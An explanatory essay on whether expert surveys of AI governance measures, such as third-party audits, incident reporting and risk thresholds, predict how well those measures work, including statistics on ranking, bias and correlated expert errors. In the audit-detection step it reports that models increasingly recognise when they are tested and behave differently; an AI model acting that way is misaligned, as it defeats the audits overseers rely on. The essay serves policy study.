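# Do expert ratings of AI governance measures predict how well the measures work?

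## What it means for an expert rating to predict effectiveness

AI governance measures are rules, practices and safeguards meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. They include outside audits of models, duties to report incidents to a government, and risk thresholds that oblige a developer to stop work on a model that crosses them. Most of these measures are new and few have a record of results, so researchers have asked experts about them. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts on 50 practices. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. Both research teams offered their results to policymakers to help them choose what to require.

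Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require audits before a powerful model goes on sale, and has a survey in which most experts agreed that audits reduce risk. The regulator can be fairly sure that experts think well of audits, but much less sure whether an audit rule would reduce harm, by how much, and whether the same money would do more elsewhere. How useful the survey is as evidence on these points depends on the questions the experts answered.

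### Support, ratings and forecasts

Schuett and colleagues asked experts how much they agreed with statements such as "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) An expert who strongly agrees with this statement supports audits, but may do so because they believe audits prevent harm, because audits seem cheap, or because they think the public has a right to outside scrutiny whatever it finds. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons, and they list this as a limitation of their study.

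The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two reviewers assess the survey. One warned against treating abstract agreement as a sign of what would happen in practice (*Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, 2025). This reviewer wondered whether respondents would still back third-party audits that significantly delayed product releases (reprinted in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*). The other reviewer said that agreement "could indicate a host of different things".

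Uuk and colleagues came closer to the regulator's question. They asked experts whether each measure "would effectively reduce" four kinds of risk, on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They caution that agreement does not amount to support for adopting the measure, since they did not ask experts to weigh its costs. An expert can expect a measure to be effective without supporting it, or the reverse.

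When experts answer a question about a measure's effect on an agreement scale, they give a rating rather than a testable prediction, because no later event can show that "somewhat agree" was wrong. Agreement is also a poor measure of how large an effect experts expect. Suppose every expert thinks measure X would cut a risk by 1%, while six in ten think measure Y would cut it by 10% and the rest think Y would do nothing. If experts agree that a measure works whenever they expect any reduction, X gets 100% agreement and Y gets 60%, although the average expected cut is 1% for X and 6% for Y. A regulator who ranked the measures by agreement would pick the one with the smaller average expected effect.

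A forecast can be checked against what later happens. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, collected 772 forecasts from 106 people, mostly researchers, about three field experiments before anyone knew the results. One of the experiments, in Mozambique, tested home visits by community workers, and forecasters predicted how much the visits would change the share of households in which someone had taken an HIV test in the past year. Because each forecast was a number for a defined outcome, anyone can calculate how far off it was once the trial is over.

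The size of an expert's numerical forecast depends partly on the form the expert fills in. DellaVigna and colleagues had some forecasters answer by moving a slider, and chose at random whether it ran to 0.5 or 1.0 standard deviations in either direction (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of an outcome and serves as a common unit for different kinds of effects). The average forecast was 0.12 on the narrow slider and 0.21 on the wide one. Cutting off high answers doesn't explain the gap, because only one person moved the narrow slider to its end. Both groups still expected the same effect to be the smallest, that on school dropout in a Rwandan teacher-training programme, so the ranking of forecasts may depend less on the form than their size does. An agreement scale has no units, so each expert has to decide how large an effect "strongly agree" requires.

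### Effectiveness as a difference

Expert predictions should be compared with the difference a measure makes, which is the amount of harm that would have occurred without it minus the amount that occurs with it. Only the second amount can be observed. Suppose AI incidents fall from 100 a year to 80 after an audit rule takes effect. The rule didn't necessarily prevent 20 incidents a year. It prevented five if better training methods would have reduced the number to 85 anyway, and 50 if growing use of AI would have raised it to 130. *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation* describes estimating the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the rule, as the most demanding part of judging a rule after the fact, although environmental regulators have had decades of pollution measurements to work with.

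A measure reduces harm through a series of steps, and it can fail at any of them. To return to the audit rule with invented figures, suppose that 100 models would each cause serious harm if their developers released them unchanged.

- **Adoption.** The law covers 80 of the 100.
- **Compliance.** The developers of 60 give auditors the access that the law demands.
- **Detection.** The auditors find the fault in 30. Finding faults is hard partly because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, models increasingly recognise when they are under test and behave differently.
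- **Changed conduct.** The developers repair or withhold 15. A participant in a pilot survey that Uuk and colleagues ran had this step in mind when commenting that audits have power only if someone has defined acceptable risk and models that fail stay off the market.
- **Less harm.** If the developers' own testers would have caught five of the 15 faults anyway, the rule prevents harm from ten models. It prevents less still if people who wanted to misuse a withheld model can get the same help from another one.

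Anyone claiming that ratings predict how measures perform needs to specify which step they mean, because experts might be good at judging which measures companies will adopt but poor at judging which ones prevent harm. Evidence about adoption is also easier to get than evidence about harm. For example, signatures to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are public, and more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, found no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. It also said it was too early to assess in detail how new laws in Europe, South Korea and California would affect actual harm.

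The wording of a survey can also remove steps from the chain. Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume that every measure was "legally required, well-executed, and overseen by a competent regulator". They reasonably wanted to learn what experts thought of the measures themselves, apart from weak enforcement. But experts can read this instruction in different ways. If an expert with the beliefs in the audit example assumes only that adoption and compliance are perfect, auditors still find half of the 100 faults and developers act on half of those, so the rule deals with 25 models instead of 15. If the expert also takes "well-executed" to mean that auditors miss nothing, the rule deals with 50. If the expert further assumes that a competent regulator forces developers to act on every finding, it deals with all 100. The same beliefs about auditing can therefore produce very different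 answers, depending on how generously the expert reads the instruction.

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may have led the survey to overstate practical impact. It can also change how the measures rank, since some are much harder to carry out than others. For example, a measure that would remove 40% of a risk in ideal conditions but achieves only three-tenths of that in practice removes 12% of the risk. A measure that would remove 20% in ideal conditions and achieves nine-tenths of that removes 18%.

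### Order, size and probability

An expert can be accurate in one sense but not in others. Suppose five measures reduce a risk by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on an agreed scale, and two experts forecast the reductions.

| Measure | True reduction | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 3 |

Expert A puts the measures in exactly the right order, so A's ranking accuracy is perfect. A also overstates every effect, and the average overstatement, 9 points, is A's bias. Expert B's overstatements and understatements cancel out, so B has no bias, but B's answers don't rank the measures at all.

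A common way to sum up such errors is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and truth. Expert A's gaps are 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, which gives a mean squared error of 99. Expert B's gaps are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, which gives 2. B scores far better, even though B's forecasts are no help in choosing between measures. A's 99 is the sum of the square of A's bias, 81, and a remainder of 18 that arises because A's overstatement grows with the size of the effect. Dividing A's forecasts by four would remove both parts. A regulator with results for one or two measures could discover that correction and apply it to the rest, but no similar correction would fix B's forecasts.

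Which expert the regulator should prefer depends on the decision. If it has money for only two measures, it needs to know how the measures rank. Following A, it would choose measures 4 and 5, which are worth 9 points together. B's answers give it no basis for choosing, so it would have to pick two at random, for an average of 6 points.

The result changes if the regulator can adopt any number of measures, but each costs the equivalent of 3.5 points of risk reduction. Only measures 4 and 5 are worth their cost. Expert A's figures all exceed 3.5, so a regulator who trusts A adopts all five and gains 15 points of reduction at a cost equivalent to 17.5. A regulator who trusts B adopts none and breaks even. Trusting A leads to the worse result despite A's perfect ranking, because the decision depends on how much each measure reduces risk.

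The size of the forecast effects also matters when the regulator wants to know whether the whole package would make a technology safe enough to allow. If the measures' effects are additive, the package removes 15 points. B's forecasts also total 15, but A's total 60.

Some decisions, such as whether to keep an emergency team on standby, depend on a probability. Experts advising on these decisions need to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance should happen. Calibration alone can take little skill. If one audit in ten uncovers a serious fault, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance before every audit is well calibrated but cannot identify which models are more likely to have a fault.

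Ranking accuracy is the only one of these kinds of accuracy that researchers can test with agreement ratings. They can check whether measures with higher ratings turn out to have larger effects. They cannot calculate bias, because the ratings have no units, or assess calibration, because the ratings don't include probabilities. Even if a survey ranked the measures accurately, the regulator could not tell from the ratings whether any measure was worth its cost.

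### Limits on any test of ratings

Two features of the data can make ratings look poor at ranking even where experts know something. One is disagreement. If one expert ranks audits first and another ranks them last, at least one of them is wrong, and a typical expert's ratings cannot follow the truth closely when experts differ widely. Statisticians express this through reliability, the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects something stable and not random noise. It runs from 0 to 1. Provided the noise in the ratings is unrelated to the noise in the measured effects, the correlation between them has a ceiling:

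$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{R_{\text{ratings}} \times R_{\text{outcomes}}}$$

If a single expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.25 and the measured effects have a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling on their correlation is √(0.25 × 0.64), or 0.4, even if the stable part of the expert's judgement matches the truth perfectly. Averaging over experts raises the ceiling because individual quirks cancel. The average of *n* experts, each with reliability *R*, has a reliability of *nR*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*R*). With 15 such experts, reliability reaches 0.83 and the ceiling rises to 0.73. Adding experts does not reduce the noise in the measured effects.

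Expert ratings must be reliable to predict effectiveness accurately, but reliable ratings can still be inaccurate. Experts who have all read the same mistaken article will agree closely, so their average rating will be very reliable even though it is wrong.

The other difficulty is that the ratings offer few differences to test. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, an average of 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings were disagreements. On a scale from −2 to 2, the lowest of the average ratings of the 50 practices was 0.4, and the top five were all between 1.8 and 1.9. With 51 respondents, the order at the top could change if a few people changed their minds.

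Some of this crowding comes from how researchers choose what to ask about. Schuett and colleagues drew their statements from AI companies' current or planned practices, proposals in the literature and discussions with experts. Uuk and colleagues selected measures using criteria that included past recommendation by experts and evidence of success in related fields. Measures that experts think useless were therefore unlikely to appear in either questionnaire. Such selection weakens the correlation between ratings and effectiveness even when the underlying relationship is strong. For example, if ratings correlate with true effects at 0.7 across all the measures anyone might propose, and the list keeps only half the original spread of ratings, the correlation within the list is about 0.44 by the standard correction formula.

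Schuett and colleagues regard the high agreement as a strength because it shows which practices have broad support as a basis for standards, and for that purpose it may well be one. But they also suggest that American regulators and legislators use the findings to prioritise between interventions, which depends on the differences between measures, not on the general level of approval. Uuk and colleagues had each respondent select the ten most effective of the 27 measures, which helps somewhat because respondents had to leave out 17. A proper test of ranking would also include some measures that experts expect to achieve nothing.

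## What surveyed experts have said about AI governance measures

Since 2023, researchers have published five surveys in which experts judged ways to reduce the risks of AI. Outside audits ranked near the top in two surveys and near the bottom in a third. Much of this difference arises because the panels were judging different things. None of the five teams checked the experts' answers against what the measures achieved, so the surveys cannot show which panel was right.

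### Support for practices at AI companies

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people they regarded as leading experts to take their 2023 survey, and 51 (55.4%) responded. Their comparisons between sectors used 25 people from AGI labs (companies that aim to build AGI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic), 13 academics and 13 people from civil society. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, and respondents gave about 45 ratings each on average, which works out to roughly 15 seconds per rating.

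Seven practices had the agreement of 98% of respondents:

- risk assessments before deployment
- tests for dangerous capabilities
- third-party audits of models
- outside red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses
- restrictions on how people can use a model
- monitoring of models in use
- internal review of research before publication

Of the 51 respondents, 50 (98%) supported model audits. Audits of a lab's governance structures had less support, averaging 1.3 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.8 for model audits.

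Respondents were less supportive of some practices that would give outsiders a say or hold back a release. Warning other labs before deploying a powerful model had the lowest average rating, 0.4. A rule against deploying models much more capable than any existing ones averaged 0.6 and drew the most disagreement, from 16.2% of those who answered. Notifying a government before deployment averaged 0.9. But respondents strongly supported reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other labs (1.7) and pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.6).

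Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. The statement about audits does not specify who the auditors would be, how much access they would get or what would happen to a model that failed. It also gives no date, and the researchers note that some respondents may have been thinking of the next year or two and others of the period just before AGI arrives. While the survey was open, 21 of the invited experts attended an online workshop, where participants listed obstacles to establishing best practices. One was the lack of suitable evaluation criteria, including for model audits, which survey respondents supported almost unanimously. This lends some support to the Unjournal reviewer's warning against reading abstract agreement as a guide to practice.

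Lab staff were more favourable than other respondents, averaging 1.54 across all the practices, against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Schuett and colleagues report these gaps as statistically significant, but their test treated every rating as a separate observation. Someone inclined to agree will agree with many statements, so 45 ratings from one person carry much less information than 45 from different people. The gaps are therefore less certain than the test result suggests. The researchers also found no significant difference between sectors on any single practice.

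### Effectiveness under a competent regulator

Of the 303 experts Uuk and colleagues invited to their 2024 survey, 76 (25%) responded. They judged 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They were to assume that each measure was legally binding and well executed, and that the regulator was competent. Three measures stood out. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of experts agreed that incident reporting would be effective, 62% to 87% agreed about third-party audits before deployment, and 70% to 86% agreed about risk assessments before deployment.

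The best scores for the three measures are within five percentage points of each other, while agreement about audits varied by 25 points from one risk to another. With 76 respondents, a result of 87% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the scores are too close to show whether incident reporting is better than auditing. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the experts thought well of all three measures and that the value of an audit depends on the risk it is meant to address.

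The survey by Uuk and colleagues had a low response rate, so its result could have changed more if everyone invited had replied. In the 2023 survey, the 50 people who supported audits made up 54% of those invited, so they would have been a majority even if everyone who didn't reply had opposed audits. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, the corresponding figure is 66 people (87% of the 76 who replied), or 22% of those invited. Nothing suggests that the 227 experts who didn't reply opposed audits, but people who find these measures pointless may be less willing to spend time rating them.

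### Agreement and disagreement about thresholds

A survey on risk thresholds is evidence that experts don't simply agree with whatever researchers put in front of them, which could otherwise explain why they approve of nearly everything on a list. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) define a threshold as a point set in advance above which a developer has to take further precautions. They invited 379 people, most of them from an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Of these, 166 took part (43.8%) and 116 completed the survey, which ran in September and October 2024 and contained 98 statements.

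Many of the statements described rival designs, and respondents rejected some of them firmly. They gave an average score of −1.43 to the idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds, and −0.42 to the idea that governments alone should. The highest average, 1.56, went to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold. Experts were most divided over whether to define some thresholds by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

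Respondents from companies differed from the rest on several points. They gave an average rating of −0.17 to using compute thresholds to pick out systems for closer scrutiny, compared with 0.79 from everyone else. They gave 0.50 to telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33. These are among the largest gaps across 98 statements, and some large gaps will appear by chance in a list that long. They still suggest that the make-up of a panel can change a measure's average rating by most of a point on a five-point scale.

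The survey gives policymakers a fairly detailed account of how experts would design thresholds. It is much weaker evidence that thresholds are worth having, because the researchers did not ask whether thresholds are appropriate or for which problems. They acknowledge that the questionnaire may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Some respondents questioned the whole approach in the comment boxes.

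### Doubts about mandatory measures

A panel of American experts was much less optimistic. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar ran a Delphi study for RAND, an American research organisation, and reported it in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in several rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, 24 experts in AI technology and policy considered 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The aim was to find measures that would give people, and AI developers in particular, an incentive to make catastrophes less likely, including large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI.

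The panel rated most of the 11 categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. It considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what were among the least promising. The experts thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. They also grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories between the first round and the last.

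Romanosky and colleagues conclude that decision-makers may do best to concentrate on measures that don't need the federal government. Their examples are well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they probe a company's models for faults. This advice is sensible if the panel read American politics correctly, but advice like this dates quickly, because predictions about what Congress will pass should go out of date sooner than judgements about whether an audit can find a dangerous fault. The experts gave their answers just as a new administration was taking office, and RAND published them 13 months after the last round.

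### Risk with and without mitigations

Only the newest of the five surveys produced numerical estimates of how much difference mitigation would make. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The team, from the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, could track responses for two of its four recruitment channels. It invited 826 people through those two, and 163 (20%) answered.

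Experts judged 24 kinds of risk, but each rated severity only for the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of severity raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each of these risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no further AI-specific mitigations. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

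The difference between the two answers implies how much the experts thought the mitigations would achieve. The table gives this difference for four of the five risks that the experts rated most severe. The reductions are approximate because the study reports the figures with mitigations as whole percentages.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Relative reduction |
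|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |

On average, the panel expected mitigation to remove between two-fifths and three-fifths of the danger. That is a large effect, but it can't be attributed to any particular measure. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policy packages. In the written comments, one expert on discrimination listed bias audits, more diverse training data, human oversight and basic regulatory compliance, and lowered the chance of severe harm from 30% to 20%. An expert on toxic content listed safety filters, labels on synthetic media and pressure from advertisers. The average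 would not show whether one expert expected most of the reduction to come from audits while another left audits out.

The estimates also exclude any benefit from existing practices, because business as usual assumes that those practices continue. This matters for comparisons with the other surveys. In 2023, for example, Schuett and colleagues described red teaming as already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Any benefit from that red teaming would be present in both scenarios, so the difference between them would not include it.

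The absolute falls in the table were largest for risks that started high, which, as Saeri and colleagues point out, simply had further to fall. The falls are therefore a poor guide to which risks are easiest to reduce. An expert who cut every estimate by 45%, without any view about which risks are tractable, would lower a 21.5% risk by nearly ten points and a 10% risk by 4.5. Percentage reductions avoid this problem, but experts who start with high estimates dominate the averages. Suppose one expert lowers a risk from 40% to 20% while nine others give it 1% in both scenarios. The panel's average falls from 4.9% to 2.9%, a reduction of 41%, although nine in ten experts expect no change. The actual panel was less lopsided, since the expected severity of every risk fell fairly consistently across experts, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe.

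The form of the question may also have contributed to the effect. The same experts answered for both scenarios, one of which had "mitigations" in its name, so entering identical figures would have implied that no mitigation would help. Comments on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals in conflict with human ones, were often sceptical about mitigation. One expert expected it to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount". Yet the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misalignment fell by nearly half, dropping eight points to 9%. Perhaps the sceptics were more likely to leave a comment, or experts may have found it easier to enter a lower figure than to explain what would reduce the risk.

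Unlike agreement ratings, these answers give probabilities for outcomes by a set date, but they will still be hard to check in 2030. Only one of the two scenarios can happen, and people may disagree about which one did, because the study gives no test for whether efforts were "pragmatic". Adding up the reductions would not give the total benefit of mitigation, because the risks overlap. MIT's Sloan business school reports that the researchers warn against combining the probabilities into a single figure.

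Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask which mitigations would work or how feasible they were. They also note that their panel consisted of AI risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Other researchers have asked forecasters about specific safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks.

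### Why the panels differ on audits

Four of the surveys covered audits or outside verification in some form.

| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 51 | Whether labs should commission model audits | Third of 50 practices |
| Uuk and colleagues | 76 | Whether audits would reduce risk if required by law and well run | Among the top three of 27 measures |
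| Schuett and colleagues, on thresholds | 166 | Whether outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | First of 98 statements |
| Romanosky and colleagues | 24 | How promising mandatory audits are as American policy | Among the least promising of 11 categories |

One expert could give all four answers without contradiction: AI companies should hire outside auditors, an audit law would work if a capable regulator enforced it, the United States is unlikely to pass one, and it would be unlikely to enforce one well. Doubts about adoption can change how measures rank, as can poor execution. Suppose an expert thinks a well-run audit regime would remove 30% of a risk and a disclosure programme 5%. Audits rank far higher on the question that Uuk and colleagues asked. But if the expert gives an audit law a 10% chance of adoption and expects poor execution to halve its effect, its expected reduction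 is 30% × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.5%. If the disclosure programme has a 60% chance of adoption and keeps 80% of its effect, its expected reduction is 5% × 0.6 × 0.8, or 2.4%, which puts it ahead of audits.

The RAND results contain another sign that the panel was reacting to compulsion more than to auditing. The panel rated voluntary safety standards among the most promising categories and mandatory ones among the least. All three of the lowest-rated categories require a government to force companies to do something, while neither of the top two does. The panels also agree on disclosure. Incident reporting, which scored highest with Uuk and colleagues' panel, closely resembles the incentives to find and disclose risks that the American experts favoured.

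Experts who doubt that governments will act may still think governments should. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the panel gave governments, regulators and standards bodies high responsibility for nearly all of the 24 risks, alongside the developers of general-purpose AI. The panel was judging who ought to deal with the risks and has the means to do so. More than two-fifths of the panellists who gave a region were from North America, and they could have given these answers while expecting the US government to do little.

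Feasibility may not account for the whole gap. The RAND panel also considered desirability, and an expert can find mandatory audits undesirable for reasons unrelated to Congress. They might expect the audits to become a formality, or to protect large companies that can afford them. An expert with these doubts really does disagree with one who thinks audits reduce harm. Because "promising" combines feasibility and desirability, we can't tell from the position of audits on the RAND list how many of the 24 experts had each kind of objection.

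The choice of respondents could also have mattered, but the sector they worked in is an unlikely explanation. Only one of the 51 people in the 2023 survey failed to agree with model audits, so at least 12 of its 13 academics and at least 12 of its 13 civil society respondents supported them. Reweighting that panel by sector could not push audits towards the bottom of the list. The choice of respondents could explain the result only if RAND recruited people whose views were almost absent from the earlier sample. This is possible, because Schuett and colleagues say that their selection probably favoured experts they already knew, and they looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance. RAND's panel was based entirely in the United States, and each member made up more than 4% of it, so a few different invitations could have changed the order of the 11 categories.

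Agreement between surveys is also weaker evidence when they draw on some of the same people, which is hard to avoid in a field this small. The 2023 survey lists Jessica Newman and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh among its respondents, and both co-wrote the study by Saeri and colleagues. Many of that study's co-authors also served on its panel. Elie Alhajjar co-wrote both that study and the RAND report.

On balance, the difference in questions is the better explanation, because it could produce the whole gap by itself and it fits the way the RAND panel separated voluntary from mandatory standards. A simple, direct test would be to ask one panel three separate questions about the same audit rule: how much it would reduce a defined risk if well executed, how likely a government is to adopt it, and how much of the effect would remain under ordinary enforcement. Saeri and colleagues propose a similar test,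 a Delphi study in which experts assess individual mitigations for effectiveness and tractability.

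## Four views of what expert agreement shows

A regulator with no data on outcomes still has to decide how much weight to give a survey in which most experts favoured outside audits. Some researchers would treat the agreement as a usable guide to what works. Others would discount it because experts share so many sources. A third group would set it aside until the experts had made forecasts that someone could score. A fourth would read it as evidence of support, which helps a measure get adopted but doesn't predict its effects. A person can hold more than one of these views, for example that ratings are weak evidence of effectiveness but good evidence of support.

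### Agreement as a usable guide

One reason to rely on experts is that direct evidence can take too long to arrive. A study of whether an audit rule reduces harm would take years, and it could not start until some government had adopted the rule. When Uuk and colleagues published their survey in November 2024, the European Union's guidance for developers of general-purpose AI was due in May 2025. Bolger and Wright, in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, argue that people need expert judgement unless a problem is routine and short-term and objective data are plentiful. AI governance is not a routine, short-term problem, and it lacks plentiful objective data.

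M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has spent much of his career asking scientists for probability judgements on subjects such as climate change. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) calls such judgements a valuable addition to other evidence. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based partly on that article, he adds that they can guide a decision that must be made well before the research could be completed, but are not a cheap replacement for research.

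Experts also know something about how the measures work. In written comments, some of Uuk and colleagues' respondents expected emergency drills to help with sudden crises but not with slow problems such as bias. They doubted that "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model, was mature enough to rely on, partly because people might be able to recover the knowledge. Engineers can test claims such as whether the knowledge is recoverable in a laboratory, long before anyone can measure harm.

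The statistical part of the case is that averaging cancels individual errors. Suppose *n* experts estimate how much a measure would reduce a risk. If *T* is the true reduction, *xᵢ* is one expert's estimate and *x̄* is the average estimate, then

$$(\bar{x}-T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-T)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of the experts' average estimate equals the average of their individual squared errors minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose a measure cuts a risk by 10% and three experts estimate 6%, 12% and 18%. Their squared errors are 16, 4 and 64, which average 28. The variance around their average estimate of 12% is 24. The squared error of the average is 28 − 24, or 4, so a regulator who used the average would usually do much better than one who picked an expert at random.

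This identity holds however much or little the experts know, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate average. If the three experts had estimated 16%, 18% and 20%, their average squared error would have been about 67 and the spread less than 3, so the average would still have been wrong by eight points. Averaging removes little error when the answers are close together. Anyone who trusts a nearly unanimous panel therefore needs a reason to think that the individual experts are accurate. The identity also requires numerical estimates and a true value to compare them with, so it doesn't apply to agreement ratings.

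Agreement may be a sign of accuracy. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) compared economists' forecasts of American economic output since 1968 with the actual figures. When the economists disagreed more, their average forecast tended to be further off, probably because some quarters were harder to predict. Averaging helped less than its reputation suggests. Across almost 10,000 sets of forecasts for several indicators, the average beat most individual forecasters less than 70% of the time. Economists find out every quarter how accurate their output forecasts were, but AI governance experts get almost no such feedback, so agreement among them may be a poorer sign of accuracy.

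Morgan's own conditions for using expert judgement are the best argument against using the surveys as a guide. Morgan warns that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it, and that this becomes more likely as outcomes depend more on individual and social behaviour. The effect of an audit rule depends on how companies, auditors and regulators behave. Morgan is also describing carefully reasoned judgements, often given as probabilities, on questions that researchers have tested and revised several times, whereas respondents to the 2023 survey spent about 15 seconds on each rating. Even with careful judgements, Morgan generally prefers showing the range of expert opinion to averaging it, because an average of people who hold different theories may represent nobody's view.

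### Agreement as weak evidence

AI governance is a small field where people read the same papers and often work together, so they may make the same mistakes, and averaging their ratings cannot remove those mistakes.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose the experts' errors all have the same variance, *σ²*, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. The error of the average then has a variance of *σ²*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* independent experts, it would be *σ²*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts whose average would be equally precise:

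$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If the errors of Uuk and colleagues' 76 experts correlate at 0.3, the panel provides as much information as 76/23.5, or about three, independent experts. Inviting a hundred times as many experts would barely help, because *m*, the equivalent number of independent experts, can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 3.3 here. Even a weak correlation has a large effect. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-member committee that is equivalent to only about ten independent voters when the correlation is 0.1.

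The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody can calculate the errors of AI governance experts without knowing the true effects of the measures, but researchers have measured how experts' errors correlate in other fields. *Expert aggregation with dependence* (Kallen and Cooke, 2002) used panels that had answered questions with known answers, and recorded whether each estimate was too high or too low. In a panel of eight experts on how radioactive material disperses after an accident, the average correlation was 0.55, which by the formula made the eight worth fewer than two independent experts. All eight erred in the same direction on ten of the 23 questions. If they had erred independently, each with the same tendency to guess high or low, this would have happened on about one question at most. Among five managers who forecast Dutch office rents, the average correlation was 0.32.

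Kallen and Cooke ruled out independence among the experts in only about half of their panels, and remarked that many people would have expected a higher share. But a short test can easily miss a correlation. They ruled out independence in 10 of the 11 panels that answered at least 19 test questions, but in only 2 of the 15 that answered fewer. Shared error may therefore be common even where a study fails to find it.

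High ratings in both AI surveys are not two separate findings, because the earlier survey helped shape the list of measures that the later panel judged. Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 survey as a source for more than half of their 27 measures, and Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both studies. The later panel did not see these citations, and the overlap doesn't show that the two panels made the same mistakes.

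There is also evidence that experts on politics and society often predict badly. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts over about two decades. The predictions were little better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation from past trends. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group of psychologists had teams of social scientists forecast changes in society. In *The limits of expert judgment*, published in The Conversation, they write that asking social scientists to predict how the public would react "would be bad advice". The UCLA Anderson Review reports that the teams that did best in the first of two tournaments usually did not stand out in the second, which suggests that luck explains part of their success.

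Forecasting a social trend is a different task from judging what a particular measure would do, and about 80% of the participants in the pandemic study had never made forecasts before. A more general objection to discounting agreement is that the formula depends on correlated errors, whereas experts' answers can also correlate because the experts are all correct. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled the sources of correlation between judges and stressed the correlation among the cues that judges rely on. When the cues support the same answer, even experts who weigh them differently tend to agree, and if the cues are good evidence, those experts also tend to be right.

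Shared errors also leave a ranking unchanged if they raise every measure's rating equally, but they distort it when they favour particular measures, such as those experts have heard most about.

Even if a panel of 76 experts provides only as much information as three independent ones, it may be the best evidence a regulator has. The regulator also can't tell whose answers to discount just from knowing that the experts' errors are correlated. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that simple averages perform well when there is little record of each expert's skill, because estimating skill and correlation introduces its own errors. The formula is a good reason not to trust a panel just because it is large, but it doesn't show that the panel is wrong.

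### Forecasts that someone can score

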